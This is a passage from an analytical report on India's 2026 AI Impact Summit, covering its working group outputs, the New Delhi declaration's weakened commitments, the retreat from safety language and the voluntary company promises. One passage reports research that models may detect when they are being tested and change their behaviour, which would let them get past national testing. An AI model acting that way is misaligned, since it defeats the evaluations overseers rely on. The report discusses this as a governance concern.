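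The group's second result was a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It identifies issues that a national AI policy should address, including both regulation and what Ravindran calls enablement, such as building skills and providing compute. Ravindran had chaired the committee that wrote India's AI governance guidelines, and some of the principles in the note's first draft came from those guidelines.

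The note does not tell governments which policies to adopt. Ravindran explained that countries' circumstances and cultures differ too much for a single policy to work everywhere, and that almost none of the 22 countries would have supported a prescriptive text. The second reason suggests that endorsing the note required little of governments, which could sign without changing any law. The note is probably most useful as a checklist for governments that have not yet written an AI policy.

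### What the other five groups delivered

- **Human Capital** produced guiding principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce.
- **Inclusion for Social Empowerment** produced a platform for countries to exchange knowledge and practices that they could use on a larger scale. This is almost certainly the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which appears in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents.
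- **Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency** produced guiding principles for efficient AI and a playbook on resilient infrastructure. IndiaAI had framed the group's work around AI's demand for energy and water, and the difficulty this creates for poorer countries.
- **Science** set up an international network of research institutions to connect scientists and pool their AI capabilities.
- **AI for Economic Growth and Social Good** created the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy. IndiaAI had described the problem as a gap between pilot projects and large-scale use. The awards that the group discussed in Lucknow are missing from the declaration.

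The growth group's collection is probably the easiest of these to use. Ravindran said, for example, that someone looking for an AI system to help schools reach a particular educational goal could search the collection for places that had already tried one.

### The New Delhi declaration

The official text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has a section on each theme. Each section names or describes at least one result from the corresponding group, so some of every group's work reached the leaders, as planned.

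The commitments are weak, though. Governments "take note of" most of the results, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without necessarily supporting it. They "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons. The strongest wording applies to the resilience group's principles, which "would guide us" towards efficient systems. Almost every result is described as "voluntary", and the text contains no deadlines, budgets or monitoring plans. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

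The wording also moved away from some of the groups' own language. Safe and Trusted AI became "Secure and Trusted AI", and the text does not use the words "safe" or "safety". Inclusion for Social Empowerment became "Access for Social Empowerment", and the words "inclusive" and "inclusion" do not appear either. The text refers to the inclusion group's alliance only as a "platform". It does not mention climate change or even the Global South, though both were important to the preparations.

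These omissions may have helped win over the United States, which had reportedly disliked the Paris statement's references to inclusivity and multilateralism. The US and the UK, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia.

Officials had settled the substance of the declaration before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the revised draft dated 10 February, differs from the final version only in small corrections and the list of endorsers.

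Reports give different numbers of endorsers because countries kept joining and some counts included organisations. Dawn gave 86 countries on 21 February. The ministry's total for that day was 88, which included the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 names, adding Bangladesh. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Ministry of External Affairs' list adds Colombia, so the latest total is 92, made up of 90 countries and two organisations.

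Twelve of the thirteen co-chair countries are on that list. The exception is Nigeria, which had helped to lead the inclusion group.

### Are the deliverables operating?

In June 2026, four months after the summit, the Trusted AI Commons had not yet opened. Ravindran said that India would host it, that his team had started gathering material and that an announcement would come soon. The OECD, which runs its own collections of AI policies and tools, had agreed to highlight the Commons' resources. The Global AI Impact Commons was further along. It had several case studies, and its team was working with philanthropic funders. Ravindran said it remained to be seen how initiatives like the science network would take shape.

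Outside the official process, research institutes and civil society organisations, mostly in the Global South, launched a related project at the summit, the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI. The IndiaAI Mission approved of it, but no government backs it.

The summit series has no permanent staff to look after these projects once the host changes. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a paper from a think tank set up by developing countries, recommended linking the summit's results more closely to the UN's work on AI, including its new scientific panel. Ravindran has since joined that panel. For the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, he wants countries to commit more resources to carrying out what they agree.

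## Why "impact", and what happened to safety?

Indian officials wanted the summit to be about what AI could do for poorer countries, which they argued had little time left to benefit. Safety stayed on the programme, but in the planning documents it mostly meant giving more governments the means to test and regulate AI systems. The catastrophic risks that had led Britain to start the summit series got very little attention.

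### The official case

MeitY made an early version of the argument in June 2025, when it asked the public for ideas on MyGov. It promised a shift "from action to measurable impact" and said the summit would help bridge the "AI divide". It also wanted the world to use AI "responsibly", but it did not mention safety.

Krishnan supplied most of the reasoning. In April 2025 he told a conference in New Delhi that India wanted "a leadership position on behalf of the global south" in spreading AI, The Tribune reported. By September he was calling AI probably the last chance for developing countries "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A country with many people of working age can grow quickly, but growth becomes harder as the population ages.

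Krishnan made the same point around the time of the UN General Assembly that year. In GZERO Media's *India's race to leverage AI by 2047*, he linked it to India's goal of becoming a developed country by 2047. In *S. Krishnan, Secretary, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology*, the edited text of another address, he said India had built the summit around "measurable, visible impact" because this window was closing.

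This is a good argument for adopting AI quickly, if he is right that no later technology will offer the same chance. It is a weaker argument for spending less time on safety, because adopting systems that fail would waste that one chance.

Krishnan also thought AI could let poorer countries skip a stage of development. In his December interview with CSIS, he said a country short of doctors could get better results by giving its doctors AI diagnostic tools. A bank could use AI to study the digital payments of a vegetable seller with no formal credit history and decide whether to offer a loan. Most of these uses probably do not need the most capable models, which may be one reason the dangers of those models seemed remote to the organisers.

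Indian public opinion also made a summit about danger less appealing. Krishnan's interviewer, Gregory Allen, cited an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50 per cent of Americans, but only 19 per cent of Indians, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Krishnan attributed the gap to AI mainly threatening white-collar work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India. That is plausible for the country as a whole, but less reassuring for people in the large IT services industry, which his ministry promotes.

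The officials did see exclusion as a risk. Krishnan said at a press briefing, reported by AI Spectrum India, that a few places and companies increasingly held the world's AI capabilities, a concern also found in the issue note on democratising AI resources. India, for example, generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has only about 3 per cent of global data centre capacity, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

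On 16 December 2025 the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, brought these arguments together in a speech in New York. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN published the text in *Hon'ble Minister of State's Speech on "From Action to Impact"* (2025). Prasada said that most future users of AI would be in developing countries, so those countries' needs should shape it, and that success should now be measured by the number of lives improved instead of the number of declarations signed. Eight days earlier, however, Krishnan had told CSIS that a leaders' declaration would be an important outcome of the summit.

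### What safety meant in the plans

"Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the seven themes. A government release from December, Press Information Bureau (2025), lists AI safety among the issues the themes covered, along with data governance, transparency and accountability. Lele and Pradhan of MP-IDSA described the theme more fully on 1 January 2026, discussing automated audits, tests for bias, watermarks for AI-generated content and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The aim was for every country, rich or poor, to have such tools and take part in overseeing AI without slowing innovation.

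By contrast, MP-IDSA identified the two main concerns at Bletchley Park as misuse, such as using AI to help make a chemical or biological weapon, and loss of control, meaning that people might become unable to direct or stop an advanced system. The British organisers were therefore mostly worried about what a few companies might build, while the Indian organisers were more worried about how a large number of governments could check systems that they would often have to buy from abroad.

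The two concerns overlap. Adversarial testing can show both whether a model will help someone make a weapon and whether it gives bad medical advice in Tamil. But the organisers did not prioritise the first kind of test. In its background note for the summit, IndiaAI named disrupted employment, worsening bias and rising energy use as the new challenges that demanded urgent attention. Prasada mentioned "frontier risks" in New York, but only as a topic of earlier summits. In June, the Future of Privacy Forum had suggested the safety of AI agents as a theme, but the final list did not single it out.

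Other countries changed their language too. In his essay for the Carnegie India collection, Bharadwaj counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count measures vocabulary, not substance, but the largest drop came in Paris, before India took over.

Governments were changing their institutions too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, according to Singh and colleagues. In June 2025 the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American position had hardened further by the New Delhi summit. TIME reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Krishnan did not give American opinion as a reason for the name "impact", but a host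 that wanted the United States to endorse its declaration had little incentive to put safety first.

### India's domestic policy

India's plans for the summit resembled its policy at home. In early November 2025 MeitY released the 68-page AI governance guidelines that Ravindran's committee had written. The guidelines have seven "sutras", separate from the summit's three.

Krishnan told CSIS that the guidelines' most important message was not to "rush headlong" into tight regulation. Existing laws covered many of the problems. The government could act against deepfakes under the Information Technology Act, for example, and a recent data protection law would come into force in stages over 18 months. For the rest, the committee preferred voluntary compliance, which Krishnan thought had worked reasonably well with social media companies. He did not rule out new laws later. He also described the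 guidelines as recommendations that the ministry would consider, so they did not bind the government that published them.

A government summary from the Press Information Bureau describes the guidelines as "principle-based" and "techno-legal". In a techno-legal approach, engineers build regulatory requirements into a system from the start, so companies do not have to add them later as paperwork. In her article for the Atlantic Council, Trisha Ray gives the example of India's "consent managers", institutions that let people control who can access their data. Watermarks that identify AI-generated images would be another example.

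The approach works best when engineers can state a requirement precisely. Requirements that a model never help with a biological weapon, or that it always accept human control, are much harder to specify in code. Ravindran acknowledged a more general version of this problem in his podcast with Singh, saying that the necessary technology did not yet exist, so the guidelines also relied on self-regulation, voluntary commitments and systems for reporting incidents.

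The government had announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, a few weeks before Modi offered to host the summit. Ray dates the institute to March 2024, but that is when the government approved the wider IndiaAI Mission, so she may have been referring to the programme's safety component. The institute is a virtual network with a central hub and separate cells, each with a particular task. The Press Information Bureau's summary lists it among the new institutions that would put the guidelines into practice, along with an AI Governance Group and a committee of technology and policy experts. This suggests it was still being set up almost a year after its announcement.

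The Mission was also funding 13 projects on safe and trustworthy AI. One, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, was on "machine unlearning". The researchers wanted to make a model forget incorrect, corrupted or harmful training data without retraining the whole model. This would have many uses, including protecting privacy and removing dangerous knowledge. But research on repairing models does not give India the ability to test the most advanced foreign ones before release.

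### Should safety have underpinned everything?

Ray found India's message "compelling" and liked its attention to health, farming and education. But she objected that the organisers had made safety one theme among several, when the other themes could not succeed without it.

She explained this with a hypothetical system that advises farmers on pests and on which crops to plant. Even if developers trained it to be accurate on average, it could still fail in a year of extreme weather. A confident wrong forecast could be disastrous for a farmer with little land and no savings, while a tentative one might lead the farmer to take precautions. Developers would therefore need to reduce harm under uncertainty as well as average error. This is a strong argument because it does not depend on any view about superintelligence or catastrophic risk.

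Ray's other example was closer to the concerns of Bletchley. An October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, cited research showing that models may detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Ray concluded that dangerous models might get past national testing programmes. That would also weaken India's plan, since a shared collection of tests is of limited use if models can recognise them.

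Ray also noted that the Safety Institute was absent from the summit's agenda at the time. The working group's meeting in Chennai partly addressed her criticism, but it was an event for the safety theme, and her criticism concerned the other six themes.

### Could safety become a reason to deny technology?

Lele and Pradhan warned instead that richer countries might use words such as "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" to keep advanced AI from developing countries, while presenting this as risk management. The danger would be greatest if a few governments had discretion to decide which systems were unsafe.

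They proposed keeping standards but making them clear, public and optional. For example, they did not want lenders to require compliance before funding development projects. They also suggested lighter rules for AI in fields such as farming and neglected diseases, and closer scrutiny of surveillance. The lighter rules for farming conflict somewhat with Ray's example, in which a bad system for farming advice could ruin people.

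By June 2026 their concern looked less hypothetical. On the podcast, Singh and Ravindran discussed new models that could find software vulnerabilities on their own and carry out multi-step attacks. Developers were restricting access to the most capable models, and Ravindran stressed that only two countries had them. He thought India should try to become the third, or use its large market as leverage, and he expected governments to negotiate over access. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Modi has said since the summit that democratic countries must have models that can protect their critical systems. In the same remarks he called for AI that is safe by design, with common standards and testing.

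The episode supports Lele and Pradhan, because countries without frontier models did lose access for safety reasons. It also supports people who wanted the summit to spend more time on frontier risks, since governments had named cybersecurity among the dangers at Bletchley. Ravindran said it was unclear whether Indian models could provide the same defensive abilities, because their developers had not focused on this at the start.

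### Ravindran's reply, and the 60 per cent

Ravindran rejected the idea that India had abandoned safety. He argued that existential risk was a reasonable topic for people who did not depend on AI for basic services, but that in the Global South AI could improve health care, schools and government for a great many people. He thought it would have been wrong to open the conversation there with a "0.0001 percent existential risk".

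The reply depends a lot on that number, which he seems to have chosen for effect. If the probability were one in a million, few people would want to open a summit with that risk. But many AI safety researchers think the probability is far higher, and he gave no evidence against them. Some of the risks discussed at Bletchley were also not existential, such as the risk from the vulnerability-finding models. His practical point is stronger, because officials from a country with few doctors may well be more willing to discuss safeguards once they have a use for AI in mind.

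He also said that "more than 60 percent" of the summit's events and discussions had concerned safety and related matters. This was a spoken estimate ("I would say") based on a very wide definition, which included access to AI, cross-border collaboration and anything else that contributes to safe development and use. Access alone covers the theme of democratising AI resources and much of the inclusion theme, and cross-border collaboration could describe almost any session at an international summit, so 60 per cent seems low for that definition. Carnegie India's written summary of the podcast replaces "access" with "trust", which makes the figure look more like a measure of safety than it was.

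Ravindran's general idea of safety is also broad. He counts job displacement as a safety issue when employers hand work to systems that are not ready to do it alone, and he named emotional dependence on AI as a neglected risk. People who use the word in the Bletchley sense would accept only part of his 60 per cent, though he is not simply relabelling development as safety.

There was some discussion of the older concerns. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session on international safety coordination, and opens with the problem of frontier capabilities advancing faster than the institutions that govern them. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people at the summit had discussed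 child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but in the corridors, and that none of it had reached the official outcome. So Ravindran may be right about the conversations, while the critics are right about the official outcome.

### What the companies promised

The companies' promises are the best test of this, because Seoul had produced a similar set. On 19 February 2026 Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary and have two parts:

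1. Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. Companies will improve how they test their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

*The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories. Seven are foreign or international companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four are Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Singh and colleagues put the total at thirteen, so this list may be incomplete. Ravindran said that two companies had declined to sign, which had "sidetracked" the process, but he did not name them or explain their reasons. He added that the organisers had deliberately kept the commitments light.

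In Seoul, companies had promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model they could not keep below that level. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the New Delhi text a retreat from these commitments. The text contains no risk thresholds and no conditions for stopping. Yet at the same summit Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away.

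The two promises are somewhat relevant to safety. Ravindran argued that governments cannot make sensible policy on job losses until they know where people are using AI, and the ministry gave much the same reason in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed*. Testing in more languages could also show that safeguards that work in English fail in other languages. But neither promise requires a company to look for the dangers Brakel listed. Stuart Russell, who had attended the September launch, was more positive. He told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements on safety.

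The Seoul commitments were more strongly worded, but IAPS points out that several of the companies that signed them have still not published the safety frameworks they promised. Although the New Delhi commitments are weaker, outsiders should be able to check the first one fairly easily by seeing whether a company has published its usage data.
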